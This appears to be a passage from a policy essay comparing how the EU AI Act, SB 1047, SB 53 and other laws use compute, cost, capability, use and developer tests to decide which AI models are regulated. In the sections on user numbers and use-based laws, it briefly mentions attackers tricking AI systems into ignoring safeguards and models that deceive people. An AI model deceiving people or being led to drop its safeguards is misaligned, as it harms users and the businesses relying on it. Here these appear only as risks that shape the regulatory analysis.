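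The legal scholar Hacker (2023) objected on December 9 that 10^25 was too high, because only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. The Commission wanted a small group of that kind. The disagreement was therefore about whether systemic risk begins at the frontier or below it, which no measurement of compute can settle. (The group has not stayed small: in April 2026 Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens more models would probably pass 10^25 within months.)

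### From one billion parameters to 10^23 FLOP

The published derivation of the lower threshold starts from recital 98, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and "a large amount of data" as general. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) pointed out that the recital does not define "large". The Commission wanted a test that companies could apply easily, and it considered benchmarks too immature. It chose training compute because one threshold could replace separate ones for size and data. The consultation specified that "parameters" meant active parameters.

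The recital requires a model to have both enough parameters and enough training data. A compute threshold instead combines the two in one number, so more of one can make up for less of the other. The Commission's example model therefore meets the threshold with 600 million parameters, even though the threshold was derived from a figure of one billion.

The Commission based its proposed threshold of 10^22 FLOP on how much compute developers had used to train models of about one billion parameters. Three of the four examples in the consultation were language models with 1 billion, 1.1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, which had taken 3 × 10^21, 2 × 10^22 and 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP respectively. The fourth was an image generator with 1 billion parameters, which had taken 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

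The final guidelines raised the threshold tenfold. The European Commission explained that academic groups or research nonprofits had trained several of the earlier examples only for research, and that these did not represent the models the Act should cover. It removed the two models trained with the least compute, kept the other two and added six. The guidelines do not name any of the eight.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
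|---|---|---|---|
| A, language | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| B, image | 1 billion | Not given | 10^23 |
| C, language | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| D, language | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| E, language | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| F, language | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| G, language | 2.6 billion | About 10 trillion | 1.5 × 10^23 |
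| H, language | 1 billion | Not given | 6.5 × 10^23 |

The Commission calculated the training compute of models B and H from the chip hours their developers reported. Model B's result is 1.08 × 10^23 before rounding, just above the threshold. Only model A is below the threshold, although it has the most parameters of the eight. Model G's developer trained it on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of 10 trillion.

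The eight models' compute varies almost ninefold, so they support 10^23 as a round number near the lower end of current commercial practice, but not as a natural boundary. The threshold also sets a high bar for what recital 98 vaguely calls "a large amount of data". A dense language model with exactly one billion parameters needs about 16.7 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, whereas 1.7 trillion would have been enough for the threshold in the consultation. The threshold was raised because of who had trained the example models, but the new number applies to everyone. A company that now sold a copy of the consultation's 1.1-billion-parameter model, trained on 3 trillion tokens, would therefore be well below the threshold, even though a reader of recital 98 could reasonably consider that a large amount of data.

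### Models that pass the number and fall outside

Besides meeting the compute threshold, the guidelines require a model to be able to generate language, as text or speech, or to generate images or video from text. The European Commission emphasizes language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. A system that only plays chess or models the weather therefore doesn't qualify, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it, ten times the threshold.

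Other narrow models pass both halves of the test but can do only one job, so they do not meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. The guidelines' examples include models trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribe speech, read text aloud or compose songs. Each of these models generates language in some form. The guidelines apply the same reasoning to a model that sharpens images, which they say passes the test because it generates images. The final wording requires images generated from text, so that explanation seems to be left over from the consultation, which covered all image generation.

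A model below 10^23 FLOP also counts as a general-purpose model if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks, although the European Commission expects this to be rare. In the consultation, being above or below the threshold created a presumption about whether a model was general-purpose, which evidence could overturn. The Commission calls the test an "indicative criterion" in its final guidelines and "not an absolute rule" in its answers to questions.

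Specialized coding models are harder to classify. The Commission's consultation gave a model trained only on code, with 10^23 FLOP, as an example of one that might not count as general-purpose because it could only perform coding tasks. The final guidelines drop that example and state that text includes code. A provider can still argue that such a model's abilities are narrow, but the Commission no longer suggests that coding is a narrow set of tasks.

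## California's SB 1047 debate and the American compute line

The usual compute threshold in American AI legislation is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. President Biden put it into federal policy in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. California's legislature adopted it in SB 1047 in 2024, and several states kept it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill. The number has barely changed, but legislators argued over which other criteria to combine it with, and each combination covers a different set of models.

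### The interim test in Executive Order 14110

Until the Department of Commerce set its own conditions, the order, as published in the Federal Register, required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained "using primarily biological sequence data". Such data use strings of letters to record the sequence of building blocks in DNA, RNA or proteins. Companies had to describe their planned training runs, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

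The general threshold was above every model known at the time. Heim and Koessler write that it was meant for future models, and as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported reaching it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts 10^26 at roughly five times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a lasting rule that would require quarterly reports, again with a threshold of 10^26. The law firm Akin Gump summarized the proposal in *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. President Trump revoked the executive order four months after the proposal.

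The order does not explain why the biological threshold is a thousand times lower. One likely reason is that developers train biological models with much less compute, so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed them all. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialized biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. The largest of the nearly one hundred models surveyed in Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model with 100 billion parameters that researchers in China trained on a trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the biological threshold but less than a hundredth of the general one. More than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the biological threshold, so it fell among the largest existing models.

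Another possible reason is that compute may produce more danger when a developer uses it to train a model on biology. A witness told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that systems trained on biological data "will learn for less computational power how to make a bioweapon". This is plausible, since most of a chatbot's training covers other subjects, but it is hard to show that the danger begins anywhere near 10^23.

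Some biological tools use far less compute than that. RoseTTAFold, a popular program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has 130 million parameters. According to *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023), training it took at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/270 of the biological threshold, and would have cost about $10,000. Heim and Koessler doubt that a compute threshold suits such tools, because data quality matters much more for them and because so many laboratories can afford to build them. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, adds that the tools differ so much from one another that compute is probably a worse indicator of risk for them than for chatbots.

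The word "primarily" left another gap, this one in the biological threshold. Galactica, a language model with 120 billion parameters, was trained partly on protein and gene databases and took more than 10^23 operations to train. Halstead counts it among three known models above the biological threshold, but Epoch AI thinks the order probably did not cover it, because most of its training data was ordinary text. Epoch AI's reading fits the wording better. Under that reading, a developer could have used 10^25 operations to train a model on every known protein sequence without reporting it, as long as biological data made up a minority of the training data.

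### How SB 1047's definition changed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the California Senate passed it 32 to 1. The final text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, required developers of "covered models" to secure each model against theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol before training began. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable and required annual outside audits from 2026.

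The version that passed the Senate in May 2024 covered a model if it met either of two tests:

- Its training took more than 10^26 operations.
- Its training took enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

The June 5 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) replaced the second test with a requirement that the training compute in the first test also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The final bill kept both conditions and added a separate rule for heavily fine-tuned versions of covered models. The bill's compute figure was the same as the one in Biden's order, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote that the bill's threshold mirrored the order's. However, the order had no cost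 condition, and its threshold triggered only a duty to report.

The May text would have covered more models over time as training methods improved, because developers could have matched the performance of a 2024 model with less compute. The final text would have covered fewer as chips became cheaper, because a run of 10^26 operations would eventually have cost less than $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the May text as a guard against covering too little and the final text as a guard against covering too much.

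A rough calculation shows how large the difference could become. Suppose that $100 million bought exactly 10^26 operations in 2024, and that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, as Heim and Koessler estimate. Suppose also that each year better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance, a rate chosen only for illustration. Ignoring inflation and any later changes to the law, the lowest amount of training compute that each version would have covered is as follows.

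| Year of training | May 2024 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2026 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^26 |

Both versions of the bill contain the figure 10^26, but by 2030 the two thresholds would differ by a factor of about 500. The initial threshold is also uncertain. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* states that 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million in 2024, so the cost condition made no immediate difference. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental price, the same run cost about $70 million, so the cost condition would have raised the threshold immediately. Annual adjustments for inflation would have raised it slightly more.

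The May text was harder to apply than the final text. A company in 2028 would have had to compare its planned model with a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which may not have existed. Under the final text, a developer would have needed only an estimate of its compute and the going price for cloud computing.

The cost condition also undermined the bill's plan for keeping its compute threshold current. In its June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and "not unthinkable" that a later model trained with 10^25 operations could. The committee therefore proposed to let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027. But the agency could not change the $100 million cost threshold, as the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms. In practice,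 the agency could have exempted more models by raising the compute threshold, but lowering it would have brought hardly any more under the law. Even if the agency had lowered it to 10^25, a model trained with that much compute would still have been exempt because it cost only about $7 million to train, by Heim and Koessler's estimate.

### The argument over who would be covered

Supporters answered most complaints about the bill's burden by pointing to its high threshold. The Assembly committee called the bill's requirements "not onerous", first of all because "they only impact models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train". In *Guide to SB 1047*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz told anyone who spent less than $100 million on training a model or $10 million on fine-tuning one that "this law does not apply to you, at all."

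Supporters also wanted rules in place before dangerous models arrived. The committee described the models the bill covered as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". It quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late". Heim and Koessler make a related case for thresholds above the current frontier. They argue that the next generation of models has the least predictable abilities and includes few enough models for a government to watch closely. A threshold that high could miss a dangerous model below it.

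A lower threshold would have required more officials and more paperwork for companies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts more than 200 models trained with over 10^23 FLOP, compared with two in 2017. It considers a threshold at that level unwarranted because general-purpose models trained with that much compute had not yet posed extreme risks. The committee worried that even 10^26 might become too low. If much larger models were common in five years, rigorously testing every model above 10^26 could overwhelm the agency.

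The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. One of their objections concerned an exemption in early versions of the bill for models that would have no hazardous capabilities. Developers had to judge whether a model qualified before training it. The Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill "effectively places developers in a perpetual catch-22", because they could not test a model that did not yet exist.

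The committee agreed that the exemption was confusing, but its remedy was to abolish it. It reasoned that the bill treated models above the threshold as inherently risky, so fully exempting some of them made little sense. This solved the timing problem and made the compute threshold more decisive, because the developer of a harmless model above it could no longer avoid the duties. Letting developers claim the exemption after training, when test results existed, would also have met the Chamber's objection. The EU AI Act does something similar by letting developers contest the classification of their models.

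Developers who publish their weights had a different complaint. The Chamber of Commerce, which also took it up, said that developers "may be held liable for downstream uses over which they have no control", and that this would impede "their ability to open-source their models". A developer can shut down a model on its own servers but not the copies other people have downloaded. The committee's amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls, and the committee told the open-source community to "rest easy". Developers still had a duty to safeguard against harm from modified copies, which is harder to fulfill once anyone can alter the weights.

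SB 1047 could have hurt small companies indirectly. Mowshowitz was right that the bill put no duties on a start-up that spent $1 million on fine-tuning, but many such companies build on weights that a larger developer has published. If the bill had led that developer to stop publishing its best models, the start-up would have lost access to them. It is uncertain how likely this was. The largest open-weight model that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was still below 10^26 operations of training compute.

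Training compute indicates risk only indirectly, through capability. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that the more proxies a definition relies on, the more easily it stops serving its purpose, especially once developers start to plan around the threshold. The final version of SB 1047 added another proxy, training cost. This gives some indication of how much regulation a developer can afford, but it can differ between two equally dangerous models simply because one developer paid less for its chips.

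### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) described the central question as whether to regulate by the cost and computation used to develop a model or by "the system's actual risks". He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", and that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

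Newsom's point about specialized models is a good one. Biden's order at least addressed them with its biological threshold, which SB 1047 left out. Restoring that threshold would not have been enough, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. At Heim and Koessler's price, xTrimoPGLM-100B cost less than half a million dollars to train, even though it used six times the compute set by the order's biological threshold. No update by a state agency could have brought such a model under the bill. Newsom's message gave no example of a dangerous specialized model, but the bill's definition did exclude the whole class.

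Newsom's complaint about false security is weaker. A legislature that regulates large models can still pass laws about small ones, and Newsom said in the same message that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. He offered no evidence that the public would have mistaken SB 1047 for complete protection.

His complaint about context applies to some harms more than others. A rule about hiring tools should look at their use, because whether they do harm depends on who uses them and for what. The setting in which a developer sells a model matters much less to whether it can help someone build a biological weapon, which is the kind of harm SB 1047 addressed. The bill required the developer of a covered model to follow a safety protocol even if most customers only used the model to summarize emails, but that is unavoidable if the same model can also help build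 a weapon.

SB 1047 also took more account of actual risk than Newsom suggested. It used compute and cost to decide who had to run tests, and prohibited release only where there was an unreasonable risk. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends a design that Heim and Koessler also favor, in which compute is only an "initial filter" for choosing which models to test. SB 1047 followed this design only partly, because its security, shutdown and audit duties applied to every covered model whatever the tests found.

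Wiener's published reply focused more on the consequences of the veto than on smaller models. In a post quoted by Legal Dive, he said that with Congress paralyzed, companies building a powerful technology would now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". GZERO Media reported that he called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". Mowshowitz answered the policy argument more directly. In his own post on the veto, he objected that rules about use come too late if developers have already built an unsafe system, because there is "no way to enforce that on users".

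Newsom did not rule out another attempt. In his veto message, he accepted that California might have to act without Congress and could not wait for a catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he had also recruited leaders in the field to help the state.

### Would the veto's argument apply to a parameter threshold?

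Newsom wrote about compute and cost, but his argument is about size, and a parameter threshold measures size as well. Four of the biological models discussed by Epoch AI and *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* show how it would fare. (ESM2-15B is a protein model from Meta.)

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10 billion parameters | Above 10^23 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
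|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | 130 million | At most 3.7 × 10^20 | No | No | No |
| ESM2-15B | 15 billion | Between 10^22 and 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| Galactica | 120 billion | Over 10^23 | Yes | Yes | No |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | 6 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes | No |

A threshold of 10 billion parameters would cover three of the four models, a general threshold of 10^23 FLOP would cover two, and SB 1047's compute threshold would cover none. The parameter threshold covers more models than SB 1047's mostly because it is a much lower bar, rather than because parameter count is a better indicator of biological risk. RoseTTAFold falls below all three thresholds and would fall below even one billion parameters. A low parameter threshold therefore weakens Newsom's objection about specialized models but does not remove it.

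Newsom's other objection becomes stronger at 10 billion parameters, because a law with duties as heavy as SB 1047's would then cover a great many ordinary chatbots and writing tools that pose no catastrophic risk. Lowering a size threshold to catch small dangerous models always brings in more harmless ones, whichever unit the law uses. A law can meet both of his objections only by adding a criterion other than size, such as the type of training data or test results.

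For small general-purpose models, parameter count is a worse measure than training compute because it leaves out the training data. A model with 9 billion parameters stays below a 10-billion-parameter threshold however long its developer trains it, but each additional training token brings it closer to a compute threshold. A parameter threshold is therefore more likely to miss any smaller models that become as dangerous as large ones.

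### What later laws kept

In September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener had also written. It again uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, so the veto was not a lasting rejection of compute thresholds. The main change was in the duties of developers above the threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a July 2025 draft, calls the bill a "light-touch approach" based on transparency. The draft required developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, but it set no particular standard for the protocols and did not prohibit the release of risky models. These lighter duties suit a crude measure of risk like training compute better than SB 1047's did.

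The July draft covered developers based on compute alone. The committee proposed adding a $100 million annual revenue test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The enacted law sets the figure at $500 million and applies most duties only to developers above it. New York's RAISE Act (2025) and Illinois's SB 315 (July 2026) also combine a threshold of 10^26 operations with a $500 million revenue test for most duties.

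As computing gets cheaper, SB 53's revenue test and SB 1047's cost test have different effects. Suppose that in 2030 a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $50 million. SB 1047 would not have covered the model, because the training cost too little. Under SB 53 it is a frontier model, and the company has the full set of duties if its revenue is above $500 million and a shorter set if not. Cheaper chips therefore bring more developers over the compute threshold, but most of the duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. A company that has raised billions from investors but sells very little is exempt from those duties, however large its models are.

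The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, tries to deal with such companies at the federal level. Its text of July 22, 2026 still had blanks for the bill number and committee. It too defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications by the developer. It sorts developers into tiers by their total revenue and total spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, and a developer must meet both conditions to enter a tier.

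| Tier in the FRONTIER Act | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of compliance with it |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Undergo assessment by a licensed outside organization |

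A company with $30 million in annual revenue and $1.2 billion in AI spending over three years would be a large frontier developer under this bill but fall far below the revenue threshold in the state laws. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI would meet the states' test but not the federal one. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them.

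None of this deals with the specialized models in Newsom's veto message. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 came closest. It would have required the state attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, but it would not have let the attorney general regulate them without a new law. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have applied to any AI model above its thresholds, while SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply only to foundation models, which are trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences would probably fall outside both, even if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it.

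## The case for defining models by capability, use or developer

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more technical version of his objection was already two months old. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that regulators should stop treating compute as a sufficient guide to risk. Hooker, a computer scientist, led a research group at Cohere, a company that builds language models, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* repeated her main recommendations to policymakers. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

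1. A model's abilities depend on data quality, training methods and design as well as on training compute, and the relationship is changing quickly.
2. Techniques that developers apply after training can greatly improve a model while adding few or no training operations.
3. Researchers cannot reliably predict the scale at which a particular ability will appear.
4. Laws do not specify how to count operations, so developers can manipulate the count.
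5. Therefore compute thresholds "as currently implemented are shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

The later techniques include letting a model reason for longer, search for information or use other software. Hooker cites an estimate that some of them improve performance 5 to 20 times over the base level. She points out that scaling laws predict a model's loss, but forecasts of practical abilities have been erratic and are often based on fewer than 100 models. She allows for exceptions, such as code generation, which has improved fairly predictably with compute. She also complains that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

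Heim and Koessler could accept most of these premises and still use compute to choose which models to test. The premises are strongest against a law in which compute alone decides who has duties. They matter against compute as a first filter only if dangerous models fall below the threshold. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear there first, according to Transformer. That can be true even if newer small models outperform older large ones, as Hooker reports. If both are true, a compute threshold would catch the first model with a dangerous ability but miss later models that reach it with less compute.

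Hooker proposes a moving threshold. She argues that fixed numbers suit stable quantities such as birth weight, but not ones that shift every year. The EU, for example, sets its poverty line at 60 percent of median income instead of a fixed sum in euros. Regulators could likewise examine the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked against similar models on an index of several measures.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) supports Hooker's complaint about fixed numbers. Its median projection is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Hooker says a percentile threshold would guarantee a certain number of models, but that number would also change as releases increased. If annual releases grew from 1,000 to 10,000, the top 5 percent would grow from 50 models to 500. A developer also could not know its model's rank until competitors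 had released theirs, so the threshold could not trigger duties before training.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn in *Beyond FLOPs*, a 2026 article in the digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, that a compute threshold may push developers toward designs that need less compute, for reasons unrelated to safety. They add that some developers might stop training at the threshold and release a model with more errors and biases than it would otherwise have had. The second worry is more plausible for a law with heavy duties than for one like SB 53, since few companies would sell a worse product to avoid publishing a safety protocol.

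The two lawyers still want a clear numerical rule or something like it. They warn that a qualitative test with many parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. Their article does not propose a replacement for compute, and some candidates are much clearer than others.

### What the model can do

A law meant to prevent cyberattacks could cover the models that are good at carrying them out. The EU AI Act already has a capability test of this kind underlying its compute presumption. Article 51(1)(a), which Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* quotes, bases this test on "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". A small model that learned from a much larger one could therefore still qualify.

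The White House order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relies entirely on capability and sets no parameter count, compute figure or revenue test. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials.

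The text lets the director choose the threshold but does not specify who applies it to a particular model. Developers may "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model qualifies. The NSA probably decides in practice, since Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the agency administers the benchmarks.

The measures for covered models are voluntary. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

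This approach lets the government respond when a small model turns out to be dangerous, without waiting for a legislature to change a number. However, developers cannot tell whether a secret threshold covers their models, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat competitors alike. The order is also limited to cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

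Officials' discretion has already caused complaints. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation writes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The order gives no power to block a release or restrict access.

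*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that capability tests, even published ones, give results only after a model has been developed. That is too late for a law to require precautions with the training data. Defining a category by capability is also expensive, because somebody has to test a model even to establish that the law does not cover it. A regulator could rely on developers to come forward, but the more a company had to hide, the less reason it would have to do so.

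A capability test may discourage safety research. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. This would be a serious problem because the public depends heavily on these companies for information about their models.

### Where people use it

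According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, Colorado's SB24-205, passed in 2024, defined a system as "high-risk" if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Model size was irrelevant, which makes sense for a law about discrimination.

It is hard to define where a decision begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill with the same basic framework, which counted anything with a material effect on a person's access to a job or service. A business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm influences who sees the advertisement. So might an employer who used a chatbot to draft the job description. The bill exempted users that counted as small businesses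 under a federal definition, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think the burden might have deterred some other companies from adopting AI.

Use-based laws also tend to miss what happens at the model's maker. HB 1709 did put duties on developers, but only because of what their systems might decide about consumers. If training produces a model that deceives people, the business using it can do little to detect the problem and may be the one deceived. Helping someone design a weapon is not a consequential decision about a loan or a job either. These laws can therefore complement a rule about dangerous general-purpose models but cannot replace it. (They also face opposition: the Justice Department has intervened in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law, according to Pillsbury, a law firm.)

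### How many people use it

The number of users measures how many people a failure could affect. The EU's Digital Services Act uses it to select the largest online platforms, the AI Act lists registered users among its designation criteria, and H.R. 8094 would make 10 million monthly users enough to trigger disclosure. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who prefer another test, point out that attackers can trick a widely used AI system into leaking data or ignoring its safeguards, which could disrupt many businesses at once even if the model has no catastrophic abilities.

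User numbers do not account for a model used only inside the company that developed it. A developer could use its strongest model to trade on financial markets or build its next model, and the official user count would be zero. Dangerous uses by outsiders may also involve very few people. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it may not know how many people run copies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that governments may need other ways of monitoring the market for such models.

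A model's reach can be measured only after release, even later than its capability. A definition based on reach therefore suits duties that can begin after release, such as reporting incidents, but not a duty to protect the weights from theft during training.

### Who built it

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large AI developers instead of particular models. They wrote their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, before Ball joined the White House's science office. They argue that compute is becoming harder to define. A legislature would have to decide whether to count the operations used to generate artificial training data, those in a failed run that the developer restarts, and those used when a model keeps learning after release. States could decide differently, and the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

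Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies. A drug changes little once it is on the market, so regulators approve each drug separately. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its internal procedures can quickly make a safe product risky, so many rules apply to the bank as a whole. At an AI developer, a spy could steal a valuable training method or an employee could sabotage a safety system, and neither risk is a property of any one model.

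One sample clause for defining the law's scope by developer covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. That research and development includes work on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. A covered developer might have to report regularly on any major new capabilities it had found. Because the clause applies to developers, the law would not need to say when a modified model becomes a new one.

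The clause would also need detailed accounting rules, such as how much of a data center's cost counts as research when a company uses it both to train models and to serve customers. A company might also divide its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways of treating related companies as one. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate much smaller developers if dangerous abilities spread to their models.

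*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is more skeptical of developer-level tests. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a small organization can build an influential and potentially risky model, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI may look small by measures such as head count. General measures of company size could also cover a large firm from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan do, avoids this last problem. So does SB 53, because its $500 million revenue threshold applies only to a company that has trained a frontier model.

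Anthropic (2026) combines revenue with research spending and compute in a framework for American legislation published in June. A developer would be covered if it met both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The spending test would cover many newcomers that a revenue test would miss, but a start-up that had no revenue and spent $900 million a year would still be exempt, however capable its model. Anthropic's suggested revenue cutoff has also risen. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, which the company published a year earlier, suggested around $100 million as an example, a fifth of the new figure.

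Anthropic has a stake in its proposal because it would be subject to these rules. The framework would give a government agency ways to block or deter the release of unsafe models, including Anthropic's. But it would also require competitors to publish safety frameworks and system cards (reports on a model's abilities and risks). Anthropic already publishes both, so its competitors might bear more of the new cost. The thresholds deserve attention on their merits, but legislators would need evidence from other sources that $500 million and $1 billion are the right figures.

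The framework says it covers models with "strong enough capabilities to pose catastrophic risks", but its two conditions measure only compute and money. Anthropic says a capability threshold may make sense later, if dangerous models become cheaper to train, and recommends that an agency review the criteria at least once a year.

### Using several tests together

The table applies these tests to four invented developers to show how much the results differ. It assumes that a model described as a strong hacker exceeds the NSA's secret threshold.

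| Developer | Cyber capability | Consequential decisions | Over 10 million monthly users | Over $1 billion in AI research | Anthropic's two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm whose model screens job applicants | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Start-up with no revenue, $900 million in research spending and a strong hacker trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Company with a weak but popular chatbot, 15 million monthly users and $200 million in revenue and in research spending | No | No | Yes | No | No |
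| Company with $5 billion in AI revenue, $4 billion in research spending and a strong hacker trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, for internal use only | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A law that joined all five tests with "or" would cover everyone in the table, but it would make little sense to give the job-screening firm the same duties as the company with the secret hacking model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends starting from the purpose of each rule. A legislature can use revenue or head count to spare small businesses, test results to prevent misuse of a particular ability, and a measure of impact to address large-scale disruption. Legislators should then check how early they can know the number, how much people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it.

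The report comes from a working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, and SB 53 sought to implement the group's recommendations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The group advised against using training compute alone and thought that, if legislators use it at all, it might work best as a cheap initial filter. It found tests of risk and measures of impact promising, but was unsure which tests are trustworthy enough. The Institute for Law & AI agreed in its comments that, for the time being, compute combined with other measures was preferable to thresholds based on the developer. It warned that any number will go out of date, so it wanted definitions that officials can update easily.

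*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using compute to identify models that deserve scrutiny and some early precautions, such as security. Capability tests would then be the main trigger for further safety measures, because they track risk better than compute does. Ideally, these decisions would be based on a limit on risk itself, as in American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for that, so the paper recommends using risk limits mainly to help set the capability thresholds.

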